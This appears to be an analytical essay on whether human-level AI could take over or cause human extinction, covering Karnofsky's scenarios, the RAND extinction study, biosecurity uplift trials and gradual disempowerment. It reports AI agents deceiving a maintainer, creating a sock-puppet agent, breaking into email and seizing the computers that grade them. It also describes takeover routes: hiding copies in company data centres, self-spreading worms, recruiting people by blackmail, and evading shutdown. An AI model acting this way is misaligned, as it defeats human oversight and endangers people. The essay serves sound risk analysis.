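If many companies and governments have AI, some of their systems might defend people against the others. Suppose that H is the strength of people with their ordinary weapons and tools, A is the strength of all AI systems together, and q is the share of A that reliably takes the human side. People and their AI allies are stronger than the attackers if

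H + qA > (1 − q)A,

which is true when q is greater than (1 − H/A)/2. If all the AI systems together are twice as strong as people, a quarter of them must side with people. If they are ten times as strong, it must be 45 per cent. Real conflict is less tidy than this, because an attacker can choose the moment and a defender may already hold the important ground. But the sum shows why a balance of power works best while AI is fairly weak or scarce, and why people would later depend on the loyalty of about half of it.

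Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new military technology, but argues that it fails if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with each other. A government's own defensive AI systems might then help the ones attacking it.

Craig Kaplan, who owns superintelligence.com and promotes his own design for safe AI, argues that a network of systems is safer than a single one because its members can check each other's work faster than people can think. Shapira, in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, presses him on whether peaceful systems could survive alongside one trying to take over. Checking helps when the systems' mistakes are independent, but it helps less when the checkers were trained the same way as the systems they check, and it may not help at all if the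 checkers have a reason to conceal what they find.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how AI systems would treat people if they greatly outnumbered them, and about how reassuring it is that present systems mostly seem nice. Good behaviour now is evidence about q, but few systems so far have had a realistic chance to take power.

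### Money and recruits

A population of AI systems would need money to rent computers and pay people. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could trade in financial markets or sell new technology, and might eventually have a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. It is doubtful that trading could raise that much, since a profitable strategy usually stops working when many traders copy it, and other firms would be using AI too. New medicines and machines have to be tested, approved and manufactured before anyone pays for them.

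The early stages of a takeover would cost much less. If each of 1.6 million copies earned one dollar an hour after expenses, they would make about $14 billion a year. That money would normally belong to the company running them, so the copies would have to divert some of it, steal elsewhere or work under false names. Banks check their customers' identities partly to prevent such fraud, although ordinary criminals get past these checks fairly often.

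Human recruits would do physical work, sign documents and legally own property for the AI systems. Karnofsky lists deception, blackmail and genuine offers of good treatment under the new regime as ways to recruit people. He also thinks threats might win the cooperation of political leaders, or of the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems.

In one small case, an AI agent has already put pressure on a person. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the case in a lecture reported by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a software-sharing site. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and supported its request. The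 first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

The agent was trying to complete a test, and deceiving one volunteer is much easier than recruiting people for a coup. AI could make leaks less likely by telling each recruit very little, but the more it asked of them, the more they would work out.

### Computers that nobody can switch off

People could respond to a revolt by turning off the machines. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, and says they would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. A human ally would own it on paper, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

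A large population of AIs would need a big headquarters. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, enough for about 40 of the present-day copies in the illustration. At that rate, 1.6 million copies would need 40,000 chips and about 55 megawatts of electricity. Karnofsky's 320 million would need about 80 million of these chips and about 110 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of average electricity use in the United States. Chips will be more efficient by 2036, but a population that rivals humanity will still be hard to hide. A thousand copies would fit on 25 chips and be much easier to conceal, but they would have no advantage in numbers.

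Karnofsky's better answer is that, instead of using secret premises, the copies could stay in the company's own data centre, exploit security holes there, and make it look as if they were all busy with the company's work. Nobody would then need to hide a building, chips or an electricity bill. Whether this would succeed depends on how well the company can check what its computers are really doing.

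He also considers a world in which people run only a few human-level systems. Almost any large group of computers could still run more copies, a situation he describes with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped system could take over some servers, recruit a few people and grow from there. Restricting the number of copies therefore protects less than it seems to, unless the rest of the world's computers are secure.

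AI systems could also resist shutdown by spreading across many computers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter research on computer worms run by AI agents, in which each copy acts independently and "no single point of control can be taken offline to interrupt its spread". Such a worm could be very hard to eradicate. But the most capable models need several specialised chips with large memories, which most office and home computers lack, so the most widespread copies would probably run less capable models.

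Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, tells Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that humanity could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects that if a company lost control of its systems, someone would tell the government, which could bomb the data centre as a last resort. Shapira, the host, replies that a billion minds working at ten times human speed could take over the world, and that he can't see who has the authority and the means to stop every AI company at once.

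Korman is surely right about a population of copies in one known building. Data centres also need power, cooling and spare parts, and people supply them. His answer is weaker if the copies are spread across a hundred buildings in twenty countries and mixed with the systems that run hospitals and payments. A government would then have to decide how much of its own economy to shut down, perhaps on incomplete evidence, and persuade rival governments to do the same.

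### Physical force

To hold power, the AI systems would need a way to compel people who refused to obey. Karnofsky suggests they might build military equipment, take control of existing weapons, develop new ones such as engineered diseases, or get people to manufacture robots with hidden controls. If armies already used AI to fly drones and aircraft, the systems would start with control of some military equipment.

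Building an army from nothing is slow and very visible. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and did not reach its peak rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944, even with the full support of the government and the country's largest industries. A hostile AI would have to do something similar without alerting anyone, or while under attack.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo explains why he thinks the process could go much faster with superintelligence. He imagines converting car factories to build robots, which share many parts with cars, and having AI systems in data centres control the robots' movements. Until there are enough robots, unskilled workers could do the building while AI coached them through their phones. He expects governments and companies to want this themselves, because the first to do it would gain an enormous economic and military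 lead. But human-level systems would plan the new factories only about as well as good engineers, who often take years.

The plausible way for human-level systems to take over is to use weapons and robots that people have already built and connected. How soon this could happen depends on decisions by armies and companies as well as on progress in AI. Today, large numbers of human-level agents would find plenty of software to attack, but few machines that could occupy a city.

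Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but doubts that they would be enough. He says that in revolutions and civil wars, people can quickly start fighting when they see that others will join them. By the same logic, AI systems might behave well while their numbers grew, with only scattered incidents as warning.

### Christiano and Amodei on a swarm of agents

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, November 2026) covers how Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth, as people do now. Even Donald Trump would then have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the American military.

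His account begins inside an AI company, where agents do more and more of the research and progress speeds up. Training rewards the agents for high scores. Some find that they can get them by cheating but have to hide it, so a group takes control of the computers that grade their work. OpenAI's agents did this in July. Much more capable agents might take control of the entire company, copy themselves to computers elsewhere and keep growing. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises the later stages, in which billions of copies gain control of all the infrastructure that depends on the internet and then overthrow the American government.

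BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists means Christiano thinks AI systems might use to take over, including cyberattacks, manipulation, new weapons and commandeered robots. He also expects them to benefit from human disagreement, and says in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) that an AI system could "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government began to shut down data centres, an ordinary citizen might not know whether AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. Anyone who gave up AI would also fall behind those who kept it.

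This account is stronger than Karnofsky's in one way, because agents have already taken versions of the early steps. According to Christiano and Wiblin, the July incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, but the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The Claude agent on GitHub did treat a person as an obstacle, though on a tiny scale.

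But the later steps in Christiano's account do not depend on human-level systems. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he says he is worried about AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which is very close to superintelligence in the narrow sense. Someone could believe his whole account and still accept premise 1. He thinks the danger might be less than a year away because he expects superintelligence to arrive quickly, so his warning mostly counts against premise 2.

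His most disputed step is the one from a single compromised company to the whole world. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the interview in his newsletter, thezvi (2026), finds it plausible but suspects many people do not, and calls it a crux. He mentions several milder endings. Once an AI had secured its high score, it might have no further use for power or decide that going on was too risky, or people might notice while they could still repair the damage. In July the agents got control of their own evaluation and OpenAI later contained them, which fits a milder ending at least as well as the start of a takeover.

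Christiano (2023) told his audience that his talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, would be "a little bit on the crazier end".

In September 2026, the same month he called for the industry to slow down, Amodei claimed that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. Agents could conceivably do this with great skill at hacking and concealment and only average ability at most other things, so the claim is a stronger challenge to premise 1 than Christiano's scenario is. But a takeover of the internet would be a smaller event than the one Christiano describes. A swarm that controlled much of the internet could stop payments, deliveries and communications, and people might die as a result. People would still control the power stations, the cables and the army, and could cut networks off and rebuild them from clean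 machines. If they succeeded, even after terrible harm, it would count as a partial loss of control. Amodei runs a company that builds such agents and sees evidence that outsiders do not, but nobody has shown that agents could hold the internet against a determined effort to take it back.

### Whether the population is itself a superintelligence

One could accept Karnofsky's argument and still say that his population of AIs is itself a superintelligence. Several hundred million skilled workers who never sleep, share information instantly and have a common purpose might meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, and no present company or government has a workforce like that.

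If they do meet it, part of the dispute over premise 1 is only about the word "superintelligence". Karnofsky says that AI could defeat humanity without superintelligence. A follower of Bostrom could say that AI would need collective superintelligence, and be describing the same computers doing the same things. Using the word this way would save premise 1, but it would make premise 2 harder to defend.

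The smaller population in the illustration, 1.6 million competent workers, is a less clear case. At human speed, they would number fewer than the staff of some organisations, including the American armed forces, though they might coordinate better. At a hundred times human speed, they would do as much work as 160 million people and might well qualify.

Korman and Karnofsky could agree on the definition and on the number of copies and still disagree about whether people would manage to turn the machines off.

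## What human extinction would take

To take control of the world, an AI system would have to defeat or win over the people able to resist it. To cause extinction directly, it would also have to kill people who offer no resistance, such as submarine crews, scientists wintering in Antarctica, and the roughly two hundred inhabitants of Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with no airport.

Isolation can protect people even from a disease that reaches most of the world. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no deaths. Western Samoa, less than a hundred miles off, let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people.

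Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why the harm would spread so far, why people would fail to stop it, and why no group would survive and adapt. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. An AI system that could start a world war, for example, might still be unable to kill the last survivors.

### The RAND study

A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work through these steps in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. For nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, they asked whether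 AI could kill everyone, not just cause civilisation to collapse, and left aside whether it would try.

Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. If they were spread evenly over the world's land, there would be about one for every 12,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Jamaica, so most places would be far from any explosion. Fallout and smoke travel further, but the team judged that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. They also judged that even explosions over the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

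According to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction, though billions might die.

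They took pathogens more seriously. If a disease infects a share a of the world's N people, and kills a share f of those it infects, the number of survivors is

N × (1 − a × f).

If a disease infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them, about 820,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 alive, the disease would have to kill more than 99.99995 per cent. If one person in a thousand escaped infection, about 8 million would survive, however lethal the disease was.

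The 820,000 survivors would be scattered, with about a hundred in a city that once held a million, and many might not find each other or manage to grow food. An island that had kept the disease out would be much better off, because its community would still be intact.

Vermeer believes that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality. He thinks the main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would then have to find and kill them. The report is more cautious. It could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

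The authors think ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The authors call this "a true extinction threat", but are unsure what AI would contribute to it.

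Secrecy would be very difficult. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that they had detected unexpected emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas, about 13,000 tonnes a year, by measuring the air. Anyone releasing more than ten thousand times that amount would have to stop people from taking such measurements or acting on them.

The team concluded that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident. They accept that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population could die out in the next natural disaster.

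### What an AI would need

An AI system would need four things to exterminate humanity, according to the RAND team: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and conceal its actions, and the ability to keep going without human support. They believe it would fail if it lacked any of them. Superintelligence is not on the list, but some of the four might require it.

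An AI needs very little intelligence to have the objective of causing human extinction, since a person could supply it in a sentence. An AI might also kill people without aiming to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may seek resources for some other goal, without any hostility. People exterminated the dodo in much this way. RAND's requirement that an AI have this objective fits its three scenarios, which take deliberate effort to complete. The requirement fits less well in a world where AI systems run all of industry and alter the planet for their own purposes, although such systems would already have met the other three requirements.

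An AI's control of physical systems depends mainly on the access it has. If a company lets an AI run its chemical plants, or an army connects one to its weapons, the AI could do great damage with only ordinary ability. An AI without access would have to break in, which takes exceptional skill at hacking but not at everything else. Even then, it could not use hacking to operate equipment that has no network connection and needs a person to turn a key.

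After signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, the Soviet Union ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until about 1992. Hiding a project of that size therefore does not require superhuman ability, but the Soviet government had a secret police and could close whole towns to visitors. An AI without a government behind it would have to rely on money, false identities and lies. It might need to be much better than any human at deception to keep a comparable project going for years.

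### Surviving without people

Present AI systems could not keep running without the people who operate the power stations, mend the lines and deliver the fuel. If most of those people died, much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks. The RAND report makes the same point about a pandemic: the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then stop working before it could reach the isolated survivors.

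There are good arguments that AI would need a long time to become self-sufficient. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Those suppliers depend on mines, refineries, ships and other factories. An AI that destroyed this economy would have very little computing power to build a replacement, and the ores and fuels that were easiest to extract would be gone. Some sceptics think building the replacement would take at least 300 years.

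A thought experiment supports the other side. Suppose everyone died tomorrow, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with its own solar panel and controls two robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips can last for decades. If the robots could double their number every year, there would be a million in about 19 years. If half of all salvaged chips failed every ten years, a stock of 100 million would still contain about 100,000 after a century. The AI could also make new chips by simple, slow processes that are too expensive for any company to use.

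These arguments differ partly in their starting points. An AI that depended on the public grid and had no robots would fail within weeks, while one with its own power and capable robots might last indefinitely. Cheap robots can already cook a meal when a person operates them remotely, which suggests that their bodies are not the main limitation. But a robot that can cook might not be able to repair other robots for twenty years using scrap, and nobody has tested this.

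The AI in the thought experiment is as capable as a very gifted person. Superintelligence would shorten the transition, perhaps greatly, but human-level AI might complete it with enough time and good enough robots. An AI could become self-sufficient more safely by waiting for people to build automated mines, power stations and chip factories, which they may do anyway for profit. An AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to leave people alive until then, and they might discover its intentions in the meantime.

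### Extinction after a takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory, which specialises in such risks, replied to RAND the following month in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It doubted that anyone could predict what a superintelligence would do, and saw no reason why one should limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. Its main objection was that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about 0.01 per cent, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI already in control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

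The bombing is a poor measure of the force needed for conquest, because the Dutch had already been fighting the invading German army for four days. But the general argument is strong. Given enough time, an AI in lasting control could overcome both of the obstacles that make RAND's scenarios so difficult, the scattered survivors and the AI's need for human support. It could search for isolated communities one at a time, with no army to stop it, and keep people working in the power stations until robots were ready to replace them.

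In symbols,

P(extinction) ≥ P(lasting AI control) × P(extinction | lasting AI control).

The first factor depends on whether AI can take and keep control. The second depends more on the AI's goals than on its ability, since it might keep people alive because it valued them, found them useful, or had no reason to kill them. If human-level systems could take and keep control, as Karnofsky argues, extinction would not need superintelligence either.

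A commenter on the Observatory's post complained that it had changed the question, because RAND had asked only whether particular methods could kill everyone. That is fair, and RAND's findings still apply to an AI that has not taken control. The Observatory's argument also assumes that people could not regain control after losing it. But in its own example, Allied armies freed the Netherlands within five years. An AI that had taken control may be harder to remove, because it would not age and could copy itself, but people would have some desperate options.

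*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures against a hostile AI that has spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight it. In principle, one country could take these measures quickly and alone. But the pulse and the shutdown would also cut off services that keep people alive, so a government might wait too long to use them. Some people can live without electricity or the internet, which gives humans an advantage over an AI that has no robots or power supply of its own. People would lose this advantage as AI became self-sufficient. They could also lose control gradually, with no conquest to resist.

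Some people at AI companies think extinction is a serious near-term possibility. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the researchers as warning about rogue superintelligent AI. Hubinger's estimate therefore conflicts with premise 2 but gives little reason to reject premise 1.

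### When a person supplies the objective

A person who wanted to kill as many people as possible could use an AI that had no harmful aims of its own. The AI would only need to supply whatever skill the person lacked, without having to plan, hide or survive the result.

Very few people have had both the wish and the means. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, had plenty of money and several trained scientists. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but its attempted biological attacks are not known to have hurt anyone.

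Some invented numbers show why even a little help could matter. Suppose that 100 people want to cause a catastrophe of this kind, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in any year. Over ten years the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(100 × 10) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

The risk is about 1 per cent if AI makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed, and 0.14 per cent if it makes them 1.4 times as likely. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of improvement, which they call uplift.

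*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

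Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But a real attempt would be harder, because the organisers provided the laboratory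 and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project.

The trial's most serious limitation is the age of its models, the newest of which dated from August 2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI had often given wrong advice. Advice from 2026 models was more accurate. So part of the barrier in 2025 was bad information, which better models can correct, though they may not make up for novices' lack of practical skill. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

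AI makes a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

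Specialists disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work protects against biological weapons. In Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, experts say that AI does not yet let ordinary people make these weapons easily, because the work still takes skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. That is not much money for a determined group. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's inexperience to prevent it.

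Newer models have had less thorough public tests. The AI company Reflection asked novices to write a plan for a biological weapon with help from either its own model, Beam, or another company's, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The sample was small and included an extreme result, and nobody did any laboratory work, so the test is weak evidence either way. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

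These studies all tested novices, but trained scientists can misuse AI too. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Anthropic has disclosed five cases of misuse that could have supported biological weapons development. The users were researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic closed their accounts. Trials of novices cannot measure how much AI helps such researchers, who can tell good advice from bad and already have laboratories.

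Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has begun a biological weapons project on its own. The known danger comes from people, who can get help from AI that is far short of superintelligence, or even of human-level AI. A capable group with such help might cause a pandemic worse than any in history. To cause extinction, the group would also have to reach people who had isolated themselves, and its own members might already be dead by then.

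## Losing control gradually, without a takeover

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary people owe much of their influence to this need, and that AI could remove it without any AI system plotting against anyone. In outline:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
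2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of this work, companies and governments will use it instead, because those that refuse will lose to rivals that don't.
3. Once institutions no longer need people, they will respond less to what people want.
4. People who have lost influence in one area will find it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. In the end, people will be unable to command resources or affect important decisions, and unable to recover that ability.

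None of these steps requires a superintelligence or a sudden leap in ability. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked.

### Why institutions serve people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received close to 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Businesses have a reason to supply what workers want because workers have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most people's wages would stop, and businesses would supply whoever had money instead. Strikes would also be useless, because employers wouldn't need the workers.

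Several pressures could speed up the change. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety and minimum-wage laws, but few such rules apply to AI. A company can copy a trained AI system quickly, while a person takes years to train. Young people may also stop learning trades they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers with even less choice.

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces did not fire on about 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. An army or police force of machines might carry out an order to fire on a crowd.

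No country has had an electorate in which almost nobody was useful to the economy. The closest real test is the "rentier state", whose government gets most of its income from oil or similar sources instead of taxes. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that they depend less on their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments look after them because they vote. Neither case is a full test, since most Norwegian adults work and most workers expect to be pensioners one day.

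The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to spread them. This limits the harm an idea can do, because one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade having children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. AI systems could keep repeating and refining an idea however few people were left to spread it.

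Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data for later models, and a few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. But people did most of the spreading, so the example is only a weak sign that a culture could continue without them.

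### When one institution has to rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government tried to remedy this by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies made rich by AI could also weaken the government's will to tax them by spending money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

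Kulveit, speaking only for himself, compares such remedies to a shell game in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. People who worry about the economy expect the state to fix it, and people who worry about the state expect culture or democratic institutions to hold it accountable. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of these institutions would come to depend less on people at the same time.

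The failures might be connected, but that doesn't mean they would all happen together. An income that depends on the vote is safe for as long as the vote is, and voters could use that time to protect themselves in other ways. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, suggests that governments could give everyone shares and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income of their own that the state would not need to renew every year.

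### Accumulating damage

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and very large, like most imagined takeovers. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up and weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Forgeries and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, which causes more unrest. A fairly modest shock could then bring down one system after another.

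This scenario ends in collapse, whereas under gradual disempowerment the economy may keep growing while people lose their say in it. These harms would plausibly make each other worse, but a permanent collapse is less plausible. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, and European society recovered. A modern economy is more complicated and so perhaps easier to break, but the survivors would know far more than medieval farmers did.

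AI could also make other dangers worse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) say they think existing AI, and AI already in development, could be a "risk factor", the philosopher Toby Ord's term for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or makes people less able to respond to one. If the United States and China treat AI as an arms race, for example, they may neglect safety, build autonomous weapons and cooperate less on other dangers, and war between them may become more likely.

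Even a small change in a yearly risk adds up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year. Over 50 years the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^50 ≈ 22 per cent.

If AI raised the yearly chance of war to 0.75 per cent, the total chance would be about 31 per cent. This would not require any particular level of AI, because a false belief that a rival's AI is about to become dominant could start a war.

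Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of the ways AI might reduce these dangers, such as by helping people plan a response, so they show that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war but not that it does so on balance. The RAND team also found no plausible way for a nuclear war to kill everyone. Premise 1 looks slightly too strong if AI can contribute to a catastrophe by making nuclear war more likely, but a defender could fairly reply that this is mainly a risk from nuclear weapons.

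### What level of AI this needs

Gradual disempowerment needs much more capable AI than an arms race does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models it as a sequence in which generally capable AI displaces human workers, who then lose their autonomy because they can't earn a living. The AI has to be general because one that could do only a few jobs, however well, would leave people plenty of others.

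The AI also has to be cheap and reliable. Replacing a worker saves an employer money only if the AI and the checking and correcting of its work together cost less than the worker's pay. If a lawyer takes an hour to write a contract and 40 minutes to check one written by AI, the firm still needs two-thirds as many lawyers to produce the same number of contracts.

Human-level AI need only handle computer work, which is just part of the economy. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do about 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home. AI would need capable robots to do most of the rest. However, many of the jobs that matter most for political power, such as those of officials, lawyers and intelligence analysts, are mostly desk work.

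People might lose some influence before they have to compete with independent AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that they will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams do better than people working alone, but the AI's values shape the work more than the people's values do, human influence could shrink while humans still hold the jobs. Present models might be good enough for this to happen in some office work, but this is still a hypothesis about how such teams will behave.

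Evidence from 2026 shows that AI has not yet replaced much human work. The share of American firms that reported using AI in response to the same Census question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that pace every firm would be using AI in about 13 years, though adoption seldom grows at a constant rate. The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm may use it for a single task.

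*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This large gap is what one would expect if employers were using AI for the simple tasks they used to give beginners. But it concerns one age group in certain jobs, and the paper found no widespread displacement. Other causes, such as earlier over-hiring in the technology industry, may account for some of the gap.

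Software shows how much work can remain for people even where AI is especially strong. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one part of making a product that people want, and the slower parts limited the overall gain.

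These figures can't rule out a much faster change later. Kulveit and colleagues give a simple model in which wages rise during the early years of automation, because people are still essential for the remaining tasks, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. High wages would therefore be little reassurance. But a theory that fits both rising and falling wages is difficult to test. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including AI's share of national income and the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes.

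Gradual disempowerment would require AI less capable than superintelligence but clearly more capable than what companies and governments have today. Replacing most workers, however, could take many years even after AI could do their jobs, and someone might build a superintelligence in that time. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen without superintelligence, but perhaps only if AI progress slowed or adoption was very fast.

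### Owners, rulers and their advisers

The strongest objection is that somebody would still own the AI. Let w be the share of all income that people earn as wages, and o the share of the rest that reaches people through ownership or taxes. People's total share is then

w + (1 − w) × o.

At present w is about 0.6 and o is close to 1, so nearly all income reaches people. If AI did all the work, w would fall to zero, but people would still receive all income as long as o stayed at 1. On this view, income would shift from human workers to human owners. The critic on the Alignment Forum accepts that this could make a few people enormously powerful, but sees no reason it would disempower everyone.

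For o to fall, AI systems would have to own property themselves or spend their owners' money on things the owners didn't want. Suppose AI systems controlled 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvested everything, and their holdings grew by 10 per cent a year while people's grew by 5 per cent. They would control half of all wealth after about a century, or after about 34 years if their holdings grew by 20 per cent a year. A tax that removed the difference in growth would stop the process, so this route also depends on governments failing to act for decades.

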